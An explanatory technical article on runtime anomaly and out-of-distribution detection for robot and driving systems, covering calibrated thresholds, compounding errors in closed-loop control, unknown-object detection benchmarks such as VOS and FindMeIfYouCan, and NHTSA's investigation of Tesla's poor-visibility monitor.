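# Anomaly Detection for Learned Object Detectors, Controllers and Planners

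## What an anomalous input is, and why acting on it makes matters worse

Anomaly detection in deep learning is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data in a way that may make its output unreliable. Researchers call such an input an anomaly, or out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because a neural network returns an answer for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, and often assigns high confidence to those answers.

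Most research on anomaly detection, including most of the dozens of methods reviewed in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu et al., 2020), concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign one label to one picture. The review lists object detection, control and planning among its open questions and suggests that anomalies there could be "a high-impact future research direction", but it doesn't explain how the problem would differ. The problem changes considerably when a system acts on its outputs. A test of a classifier ends when the network outputs a label, but a car that steers on a wrong output has moved by the time its camera takes the next picture, so everything the network receives from then on depends partly on the mistake.

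### Detectors, planners and controllers

An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. An anomaly detector instead rates how unusual an input is. A planner chooses a path or a sequence of actions some seconds ahead. A controller turns the current state or observation into steering, braking or motor commands, usually many times a second.

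*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an imagined delivery drone to show how these parts fit together. The drone's perception system, which includes the object detector, feeds a prediction module that forecasts what nearby people and vehicles will do. The planner uses the forecast to choose a route, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. An error in one part can affect every part after it. If the object detector returns no box for a tree, the planner may choose a route through the tree, and a controller that works correctly will follow that route.

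The other example, a household robot arm, has no such chain. A single network, called a policy, maps camera images straight to actions. This end-to-end design leaves a monitor with fewer intermediate results to check.

### Kinds of anomaly

The simplest case is an unknown object, such as a sofa on a motorway when the training data contained no sofas. All the evidence is in one part of a single image. An input can also be anomalous when the objects are familiar, because mud, glare or fog can degrade the sensor's view of them. Rain makes the point clouds from lidar (a laser range-finder) sparser and noisier, according to work cited in Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner's survey, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*.

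An input can also be anomalous because the dynamics have changed, so that commands no longer have their usual effect. Worn actuators and ice can both cause this, and the camera image may look entirely normal. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested changes in both appearance and dynamics in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. In some runs they recoloured the block, and in others they halved or removed its friction. The new colour is visible in a single image, but the changed friction shows only in how the block moves, so a monitor that scored each image separately would have had little evidence of it. Their monitor predicts the next state from a short history of images, positions and actions, and its uncertainty was generally higher than normal for both kinds of change.

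A situation can be unfamiliar even when every object in it belongs to a known class, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Bogdoll and colleagues use a ranking of unfamiliar situations, or "corner cases", with five levels, each harder to detect than the one before: pixel, domain (the general look of the images, which can change with the weather), object, scene, and scenario, which unfolds over time.

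Finally, someone may alter an input on purpose to make a model err. Bulusu and colleagues mainly distinguish unintentional anomalies, which exist independently of any model, from adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs against a model and often disguises as ordinary data. This disguise makes adversarial inputs harder to detect with methods that measure how unusual an input is.

These categories are practical rather than exact. Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of what makes data OOD, and that a model can fail even on inputs from its own training distribution if they were rare enough in the training set. A network may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so how well unfamiliarity predicts error depends on the model.

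### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An anomaly detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher the less ordinary the input looks. One method measures how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Another trains a second network to reconstruct images, using only ordinary ones, and takes its reconstruction error on the input as the score. Others use an ensemble, several models with the same task, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A runtime monitor computes an anomaly score while the system is in use and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

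Two figures dominate published comparisons. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for ranking methods but not very informative about performance on the road, where a monitor needs a threshold.

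FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, but papers differ on which class is positive. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values (2021)* defines a false positive as an inlier that the method reports as an outlier, which makes anomalies the positive class. An FPR95 of 20% then means that the monitor catches 95% of anomalies and flags 20% of ordinary inputs. If ordinary inputs are the positive class, the same score means that the monitor flags 5% of ordinary inputs and misses 20% of anomalies.

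A camera that delivers 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary frames still flags 1,800 an hour on a drive where nothing unusual happens. That frame rate is not excessive. Bogdoll and colleagues use it to judge whether a method can run online. By their count, 13 of 25 camera-based methods could, and eight of the other twelve came with no speed measurements.

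Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, suggest that operators will often care more about the share of all alarms that are false. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is truly anomalous and the monitor catches 95% of them. In an hour it catches three or four anomalous frames and raises 1,800 false alarms, so about one alarm in 500 is real. A driver would switch the monitor off, and an automatic fallback (a simpler or safer behaviour, such as stopping) would keep the car permanently stopped.

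To average one false alarm an hour, the monitor can flag only one ordinary frame in 36,000. Raising the threshold that far also makes the monitor miss more anomalies, and how many depends on how well the score separates anomalous frames from ordinary ones. Some monitors avoid part of this trade-off by adding up evidence over many frames before raising an alarm.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from scores on ordinary data not used in training, so that the false alarm rate has a provable bound. If engineers pick the threshold by eye instead, they learn the false alarm rate only in use. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Engineers collect n of these scores, choose a tolerated false alarm rate α, and use as the threshold the score whose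 rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. A new ordinary score can fall in any of 100 places in the order among the 99 old ones. If every place is equally likely, the new score has exactly a 5% chance of landing above the threshold, regardless of the network or the shape of the distribution.

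The guarantee also doesn't cover how many anomalies the monitor catches. Random scores would satisfy it by flagging 5% of ordinary inputs and 5% of anomalies. And the bound is only an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, a particular monitor's false-alarm rate will mostly fall between about 3% and 7%, according to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates. They recommend around 1,000 calibration points, but a target of one false alarm in 36,000 frames requires at least 35,999 to produce any usable threshold.

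The argument depends on the assumption that "every place is equally likely". This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the probability of a set of observations stays the same if their order is shuffled. Consecutive video frames break it. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so if one scores high the next probably will too, and 36,000 frames from one hour's drive contain much less information than 36,000 frames from as many different drives. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips and many kinds of weather, while a car on a given trip will probably meet only one kind. A 5% false alarm rate across all trips could therefore mean no alarms on nineteen dry trips and a continuous alarm on one rainy trip.

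A common remedy is to calibrate on whole runs instead of single frames. Ward and colleagues smooth the scores within each run of the robot, keep only the highest, and calibrate on these maxima. Frames within a run can then depend on one another, provided that whole runs are exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* calibrates on full trajectories for the same reason. The guarantee also becomes more useful, since a 5% setting now means a false alarm on at most one ordinary run in twenty, however many frames a run contains. But calibration needs more data, because 99 scores now require 99 runs instead of the 99 frames in ten seconds of video. Ward and colleagues add that the guarantee no longer strictly holds once hardware wear, sensor drift, or changes in the surroundings or in operators' behaviour move the data away from the calibration set. This is a problem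 because these changes are among the things a monitor is meant to detect.

### What a closed loop changes

A system runs in a closed loop when its actions change the inputs it receives next. Such a system can cause its own anomalies, which is a worse problem than correlation between frames. That correlation would exist even for a camera bolted to a passing train.

The clearest account comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction of what the expert did from what the expert observed. Suppose the demonstrations come from a good driver who stays in the middle of the lane, and nothing unusual happens outside the car when the learned policy drives. The policy steers slightly wrong once, and the car drifts towards the edge of the lane. The training data contain few pictures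 from there, so the next steering command is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a policy's mistakes can add to the cost of a task. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected extra cost would be at most εT. In a closed loop, where they do, it can grow as εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10.

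*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning (2020)* gives an informal derivation that assumes the worst case, in which the policy never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step has probability ε and spoils all T steps. A first mistake at the second step has probability (1 − ε)ε and spoils T − 1, and so on. With the numbers above, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 4.9, which is within the bound of 10 but almost fifty times the 0.1 that independent errors would give. At ten commands a second, those 100 steps are ten seconds of driving. Over 1,000 steps the expected number is about 368, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times as many spoiled steps.

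How close a system comes to this worst case in practice depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. The paper also presents a method for avoiding it, DAgger, which lets the learned policy act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the policy reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The value of u is small on a wide, empty road but may be most of T beside a ditch.

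The same reasoning supports using a runtime monitor. If an alarm and a fallback end the damage within five steps of the first mistake, the 4.9 above falls to less than 0.5. In the sum, the detection delay, which is the time between the start of an anomaly and the alarm, replaces the time left in the task. This assumes that the fallback itself does no harm, which is roughly true when a robot arm stops moving but false when a car stops in the fast lane.

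Later theoretical results differ on how fast errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the error of behaviour cloning can grow only linearly in T without further help from the expert. Their conditions include a deterministic expert whose behaviour the network can represent, one set of parameters for all time steps, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results require a kind of accuracy that is unattainable when actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. They construct control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with T, even though the physical system is stable, meaning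 that disturbances die away by themselves. These problems are worst cases. In the experiments of Foster and colleagues, the error of a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, did not grow with the length of the task once they normalised the reward. Engineers therefore have to measure how much errors compound in each system.

Current robot policies contain a partial remedy. Nearly all large ones now predict a chunk of several actions at once and carry out some or all of it before processing a new image, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). The paper finds that chunking reduces compounding error, and that on a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks a policy that chose each action from an older observation did as well or better. When a policy acts on slightly old information,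 a mistake has less immediate influence on its next decision. But if something unexpected happens in the middle of a chunk, the policy presumably does not respond until the chunk is over, unless a separate monitor interrupts it.

All of these bounds assume that the policy starts in familiar situations, where ε is small. An outside anomaly breaks that assumption, because the small ε holds only in ordinary situations and the error in fog may be any size. Outside anomalies also tend to last. Bulusu and colleagues observed that most detection research assumed anomalies arise independently of one another, whereas a drone trained on daytime data and flown at night meets an anomalous image in every frame.

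### Unusual for the model, dangerous for the system

Sinha and colleagues consider judging how far to trust a model on a given input an important first step, but not enough to monitor a whole robot. Machine-learning research mostly takes a model-level view, studying whether an input is unusual for a particular model and how far accuracy falls on such inputs. Sinha and colleagues argue for a system-level view, which concerns whether the whole robot, with all its components in a feedback loop, is about to fail. In their example, a delivery drone may miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed or a nearby tree. A monitor on the object detector may be unable to distinguish the two errors, but only the tree is likely to bring the drone down. Researchers who work on robot arms still disagree about whether a monitor should look for novelty at all or detect failure directly.

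They sort the problems by three timescales, the shortest of which is a single decision. A robot must do something even when its monitor has flagged the object detector as unreliable, so engineers have to design the alarm and the fallback together. For example, if a drone's fallback is to land whenever the alarm goes off, it also needs a way to avoid landing on a busy road.

The next timescale is the episode, such as one flight or one household task. Here the monitor has to distinguish sporadic errors, which the system may tolerate, from persistent ones. Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row will cause a failure, and how a monitor could anticipate this in time. The robot also has some control over its inputs during an episode. For example, a drone trained on data from slow, cautious flights goes out of distribution when it flies aggressively, and can avoid this by flying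 gently.

The longest timescale is the data lifecycle, in which a company deploys a fleet, gathers recordings, retrains the models and deploys them again. A small drone cannot store everything it records. Keeping only the recordings of accidents would provide too little data, because accidents are very rare in a reliable system even when individual components err often. The drone must therefore select informative moments as they happen, and an anomaly score is an obvious candidate for doing this. False alarms do little harm here, because a wrongly flagged frame takes up some storage and a few minutes of a labeller's time, whereas the same mistake in traffic might cause an emergency stop.

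## Objects a detector was never trained on: the benchmark for unknown objects

In Sinha and colleagues' drone example, the object detector returned no box for a tree, and the planner chose a route through it. A detector sometimes misses objects from the classes it was trained on, but it is more likely to miss objects from other classes, because training teaches it to treat everything outside its list of classes as background.

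### How a detector discards its candidates

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an object detector typically proposes about 1,000 boxes per image. Most are useless because they cover empty road, half a car, or a pedestrian who already has a box. A confidence threshold removes most of these. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy measure for object detectors, on test images of the known classes. mAP rewards finding objects without adding false boxes. Many detectors then remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the more confident of two boxes that overlap heavily. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

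Confidence here means confidence in one of the known classes. Take a detector trained on Pascal VOC, an image collection whose 20 labelled classes include horses but not zebras. If its box around a zebra scores above the threshold for "horse", the detector reports a horse. If the box scores below the threshold for all 20 classes, the detector deletes it, and the output is the same as for an empty field. A planner will probably avoid the zebra if it is reported as a horse, but may drive into it if nothing is reported.

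Most anomaly detectors for this task score only the boxes that remain after filtering, so they can flag the false horse but not the deleted box. In one picture from Montoya and colleagues, the object detector misses the camels and wrongly reports a car. A monitor that flags the car gets a perfect score under the usual metrics, even though the camels are still missing from the output.

### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

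*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual metrics and set up the benchmark that later work adopted. It addresses detectors that mistake unknown objects for known ones. In the paper's example, a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K puts a high-confidence box for a known class around a moose. This happens because the training data contain only known classes, so the network gets no examples that show where those classes end. Real pictures of unknown objects would help, but they are hard to collect, and someone has to check that no known class appears in them.

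Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) therefore makes artificial outliers as features rather than images. A box's features are the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for it. The method has three steps.

1. **Fit a Gaussian to each class.** VOS averages the features of up to 1,000 recent training objects per class to find the centre of the class. It pools the deviations from these centres into one covariance matrix, so every class becomes a cloud with its own centre and the same shape.
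2. **Sample unlikely points.** It draws 10,000 random points from each cloud and keeps only the least likely one. This virtual outlier lies on the outskirts of the class.
3. **Train a score to separate the two.** A penalty during training pushes the energy of real objects down and the energy of virtual outliers up.

The energy of a box b in an image x is

E(x, b) = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(fₖ(x, b)),

where fₖ is the network's raw score for class k, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and wₖ is a learned weight that compensates for some classes having many more training objects than others. Energy is low when at least one class has a high raw score.

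A small example shows why this can work better than ordinary confidence. Suppose there are three classes and every weight is 1. A box with raw scores of 8, 1 and 0 gets 99.9% confidence in the first class. A second box with raw scores of 2, −5 and −6 gets the same confidence, because the conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. The second box matches no class strongly, which is visible in the energies (about −8 for the first box and −2 for the second) but not in the confidence.

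A small additional network turns the energy into a probability that the box contains a known object, which serves as the score at test time. Du and colleagues apply the penalty only in the last third of training because the features of different classes overlap too much before then. The results also depend on how far out the outliers lie. In a tuning experiment, keeping the ten least likely points per class instead of one raised FPR95 from 55% to 76%.

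On a detector trained on Pascal VOC, with unknown objects from COCO, VOS lowered FPR95 from 56.9% for the plain energy score to 47.5% and raised AUROC from 0.837 to 0.887, without reducing accuracy on the known classes. Du and colleagues treat known objects as the positive class, so an FPR95 of 47.5% means that when the monitor accepts 95% of the boxes on ordinary images, it also accepts nearly half of the false ones. On BDD100K the gain over the best earlier method was smaller, with FPR95 falling from 47.1% to 44.3%. Training on real outlier images gave an AUROC of 0.902, so more realistic outliers might not have helped VOS much. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) covers VOS and its successors, one of which generates whole outlier images with a diffusion model.

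Du and colleagues wanted every box that the detector reports to contain a known object, and they write in an appendix that drawing boxes around unknown objects was not their focus. The VOS version trained on driving images still drew 25% more boxes on unknown objects than the ordinary detector did, but this did not raise its scores on the benchmark.

### What the benchmark missed

The VOS benchmark counts every predicted box on the ordinary test images as correct and every predicted box on the "unknown" images as wrong, so nobody has to compare boxes with labels. This works only if no known class appears in the unknown images, but Montoya and colleagues found people or parts of people in 106 of them, dining tables (a Pascal VOC class) in 142 and other known classes in four. The tables were missed because the labels in those images are for the spoons, glasses and food instead. A correct "person"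 box in one of the unknown images counted as an error, and a monitor that rightly accepted it was penalized.

A larger problem was that detectors produced no boxes for many images. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, produced none for 59% of the test images from OpenImages, another large collection, and 45% of those from COCO when it was trained on BDD100K. Training with VOS reduced these shares only to 54% and 40%. With Pascal VOC as the training set, the shares were 27% and 36%. The published scores for the worst split are therefore based on about 40% of its images, and the rest could not lower a detector's score.

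Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and checked them by hand. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, they sorted the images by how closely the unknown objects resemble a known class. The "near" images contain objects such as zebras (which resemble horses), foxes and bears (dogs), leopards (cats) and laptops (televisions), and the "far" images contain the other unknown objects. They call the test images for BDD100K "farther" because CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, places them farther from the training images. The new benchmark has 7,767 images in six sets.

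It also compares boxes with labels, counting a box as a match if its IoU with a labelled object is at least 0.5. This allows three further metrics, which researchers on open-set detection, a neighbouring field, already used in some form:

- **Unknown recall** is the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system finds and flags as unknown.
- **Unknown precision** is the share of boxes flagged as unknown that match a labelled unknown object.
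- **Normalised open set error** is the share of all labelled unknown objects that the system finds but reports as a known class. Earlier work gave the absolute number of such objects, which depends on the size of the dataset.

Averaged over detectors, the scoring methods correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the near images. In the farther images, methods that use the detector's final outputs, alone or combined with features, identified about 3%, and methods that use only its internal features identified about 9%. Recall and open set error are shares of the same total, and the remainder is the share of objects with no matching box. For Faster R-CNN with the energy score, the results on COCO images are as follows.

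| Test images | Flagged as unknown | Reported as a known class | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Far | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% |
| Farther | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The last column hardly depends on the anomaly score. Montoya and colleagues tried a dozen scoring methods with the same Faster R-CNN on the near images, and recall and open set error always added up to between 40% and 45%. A better score moves objects from the middle column to the first, but it can't restore a box the detector has deleted.

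A monitor can therefore score very well on the old metrics while the system misses almost all unknown objects. On the farther COCO images, a method that scores each box using features from inside Faster R-CNN reached an AUROC of 0.966, but its unknown recall was only 4.2%. It separated false boxes from true ones very well, but few of the unknown objects had a box.

No scoring method worked well with every detector. On the near COCO images, the energy score found 24.8% of unknown objects with Faster R-CNN and none with RT-DETR, a newer detector. The Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from a box's features to the nearest class centre, found 0.2% with Faster R-CNN and 22.8% with RT-DETR. An engineer who changes the detector therefore has to choose and test the monitor again.

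Two features of the experiments make the numbers harder to interpret. The experiments on the farther images use a different detector, which was trained on ten traffic classes and is much less accurate even on those, so some of the drop from far to farther may come from the detector rather than the objects. Montoya and colleagues also started from a version of RT-DETR already trained on COCO. Its recall of 25% on the farther COCO images is far above that of the other detectors, but it had presumably already learned to draw boxes around many of these "unknown" objects.

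### Why near unknowns are easier to find

In image classification, unknown classes that resemble a known class are harder to detect. A classifier labels every image, so the monitor always has an output to score, but a leopard's features lie close to a cat's. In object detection, resemblance to a known class helps an unknown object get through the filters. A zebra looks enough like a horse to receive a box, which gives the monitor a chance to flag it, whereas an object unlike any known class usually gets no box. Montoya and colleagues similarly hypothesize that near unknowns may be easier to find because the task includes locating objects.

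Near objects also have the highest open set error, meaning the system reports them as a known class more often than far ones. Montoya and colleagues interpret this as matching the pattern in classification, but open set error is a share of all unknown objects, including those with no box, and near objects receive more boxes. In the table above, 39% of the near objects with a matching box kept a wrong label, compared with 50% of the far ones. AUROC and FPR95 showed no consistent difference between the near and far images, presumably because they leave out objects with no box.

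Montoya and colleagues still keep the older metrics because the new ones depend on complete labels. COCO and OpenImages both contain unlabelled objects, and if a system correctly flags one as unknown, its unknown precision falls. AUROC and FPR95 avoid this problem because they need no labelled boxes. Across all experiments, the older metrics correlated moderately with unknown recall and open set error, and not at all with unknown precision.

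### Boxes that the detector draws and then throws away

One remedy is to lower the confidence threshold, which Montoya and colleagues suggest as a direction for research. How much this could help depends on whether the detector had proposed a good box for the missed objects. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed 15,704 unknown objects through a detector trained on the 20 Pascal VOC classes. For 67% of the objects, at least one candidate box fitted well. The detector had no label for unknown objects, so it gave all of these objects a known class. For example, it labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

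Zhang and colleagues then gave the detector an additional label, "not known", for everything outside the 20 classes, including background. Nearly all the unknown objects with a good box now got the right label, but only 0.5% of all unknown objects appeared in the final output. The detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and background scored higher on "not known" than unknown objects did, with medians of 0.84 and 0.69. Background scored higher because a patch of sky resembles no known class, whereas an unknown object such as a zebra resembles a known class, the horse. For 61% of the unknown objects, the detector produced a good box with the right label but dropped it in the final selection.

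They rank boxes by how well they fit an object, whatever the object is. A small addition to the network learns to predict the IoU between a box and the object under it. It trains only on known classes, but what it learns about fitting a box to a horse also applies to a zebra. When the detector uses this predicted fit to choose which 100 boxes to keep, it finds 43.5% of the unknown objects, compared with 24.6% for the best earlier method on the same benchmark. Accuracy on known classes falls by less than one percentage point. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) relies on a related distinction, treating a box as an unknown object if the detector's confidence in the known classes is low but the box's "objectness", a score for containing any object at all, is high.

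These recall figures need caution because a detector can raise its unknown recall by drawing more boxes. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a dense grid of boxes, all labelled "unknown", would find almost every unknown object. They therefore keep at most 100 boxes per image, and *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) imposes the same limit. They also leave some recent methods out of their comparison because these keep a varying number of boxes. One is the detector in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026), which still uses energy for this task.

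On a version of the benchmark that introduces the COCO classes in random order, the NEST detector found 42.5% of unknown objects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only its highest-ranked unknown boxes, an average of 5.1 per image, it found 12.2%, slightly more than an earlier detector found with the same number. The missing labels are also why work on this task rarely reports precision, so it is unclear how many of the boxes are false alarms. This is a serious gap for a car, because at ten images a second, five unknown boxes per image make about 50 a second, and a planner can't brake for all of them.

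A label more specific than "unknown" would help the planner decide what to do, since an unfamiliar animal may walk into the road but a fallen tree will not. The second part of NEST assigns each unknown object to a broader group, such as "animal" or "furniture". In the hardest setting, where the right answer was always a specific group, NEST correctly grouped 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found, or 27% of all unknown objects.

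### Scoring pixels instead of boxes

Semantic segmentation avoids the filtering problem by assigning a class to every pixel. An anomaly detector built on it scores every part of the image, including objects that have no bounding box. SegmentMeIfYouCan is the main driving benchmark for this kind of anomaly detection. Its Anomaly Track contains images of objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and its Obstacle Track contains images of small objects on the road, such as boxes and debris.

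In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) train a small classifier to separate known from unknown pixels. The classifier uses features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision network that they leave unchanged. To create unknown examples, they cut objects out of COCO images and paste them into street scenes at random sizes and positions.

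Pasted objects are a poor substitute for real ones, and an ordinary classifier tends to give extreme scores to inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hölle and colleagues' classifier instead outputs two amounts of evidence, e₁ for "unknown" and e₀ for "known", and the anomaly score is (e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + 1). The score is 100 when e₁ is 99 and e₀ is 0, and it is 1 when both are 0. A feature that resembles neither kind of training example therefore gets a moderate score.

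The method reached an average precision of 94.2% on the Anomaly Track and 91.1% on the Obstacle Track. PEBAL, an earlier method, reached 49% and 5%. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, the method also flagged 5.8% of ordinary pixels on the Anomaly Track and 0.19% on the Obstacle Track. Unknown pixels are the positive class here, the reverse of the convention in VOS.

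Hölle and colleagues report a mean average precision of 90.9% and a mean false positive rate of 2.5% over five benchmarks, and they call the latter the lowest among current methods. Most other methods have results on only some of the five, so the comparison is less clear than that claim suggests. On the four benchmarks where the paper lists figures for both the new method and another method, UNO, the false positive rate averages 2.8% for the new method and 2.4% for UNO. UNO was trained on more data, so these figures do not settle which technique is better.

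These scores are much higher than the 14% and 3% of FindMeIfYouCan, but they aren't directly comparable, because recall there counts objects, whereas the pixel metrics give large objects more weight than small ones. The pixel method was also trained on pasted examples of unknown objects, and its results were weakest where the test objects differed most from those examples. On a set of real road obstacles such as boxes and pallets, its average precision was 80.9%, compared with 73.7% for an ordinary classifier using the same features. The evidence-based score helped most on this set, where the pasted examples were least representative.

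A planner also needs objects rather than pixels. In a two-megapixel image, 2.5% of the pixels is 50,000, and a further step has to decide which groups of flagged pixels are obstacles. This method's maps are more fragmented than those from methods that classify whole regions. For example, it leaves the tyres and parts of an unfamiliar trailer unflagged because known vehicles have similar parts.

### Detectors that take a written prompt

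Open-vocabulary detectors seem to offer another way to handle unknown objects. They find the objects in an image that a text prompt names, including classes for which they had no labelled boxes in training. This is possible because vision-language models such as CLIP represent images and text in a shared space, where the detector can compare an image region with any class name. In the survey *Towards Open World Detection*, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) expect such models and the older detection tasks to merge into a single field.

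A longer list of names reduces the number of unknown objects, but someone has to think of each name beforehand. A detector prompted with "sofa" can find a sofa on a motorway even if its labelled training boxes included none. Zhang and colleagues consider open-vocabulary detection suited to targets known in advance and treat finding unknown objects as a separate task. For an object that the prompt does not name, the two original failures presumably remain, and the detector may give it the closest name on the list or leave it out.

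There is little direct evidence of how well vision-language models detect unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues did not test them on FindMeIfYouCan and name them as future work, and Zhang and colleagues did not include open-vocabulary detectors in their comparison. Some researchers have used vision-language models indirectly. One method that Zhang and colleagues describe prompts the vision-language model GLIP with the class names of a large dataset, then uses the resulting boxes to train a detector for unknown objects, though the boxes still come from a fixed list of names.

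Testing these detectors fairly will also be difficult. Vision-language models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, which almost certainly include zebras, laptops and other objects that current benchmarks treat as unknown. A high score may therefore show only that the test objects were familiar, which is the same problem that RT-DETR's earlier training on COCO causes. On the road this familiarity is an advantage, since a detector that recognises camels does not need to flag them as unknown.

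## Tesla's system for noticing that its cameras cannot see

Glare, fog and dust can leave even an ordinary car barely visible in a camera's picture. In the benchmarks for unknown objects, by contrast, a person can usually see the object that the detector misses, such as a zebra. A runtime monitor for poor visibility has to assess the camera's view rather than the objects in it. Tesla has had such a monitor on public roads since 2021, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it works.

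### The crashes and the findings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Until mid-2021 it could use both cameras and radar. Tesla then began moving to cameras alone and added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

CBS News reported that a 2021 Tesla Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. By October 2024 NHTSA had received four reports of Teslas that crashed with FSD engaged after entering glare, fog or airborne dust, including the Rimrock crash. It opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the evaluation, says that FSD's controls failed to react appropriately to poor visibility.

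On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The problem description now concerned the monitor, which had allegedly failed "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

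The findings so far come from two NHTSA documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, one that closed the evaluation (2026) and one that opened the engineering analysis. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not make clear whether these crashes are among the nine.

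Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would presumably have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

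Nine crashes are few for a fleet of this size, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA also can't calculate the monitor's error rate from the nine crashes. If the monitor warns a driver in time and the driver takes over, there is no crash to report, so crash reports leave out most of its successes. To estimate that rate, NHTSA would need to know how often cars using FSD encounter fog or glare and what the monitor does each time.

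### Why a network can stay confident when the camera loses information

Fog lowers the contrast between a vehicle and its background, and glare can completely wash out part of the picture. When either is severe enough, the picture looks the same whether or not a vehicle is there. The network still has to return an answer, and the best it can do is give the one that was most common in its training data, which is an empty stretch of road.

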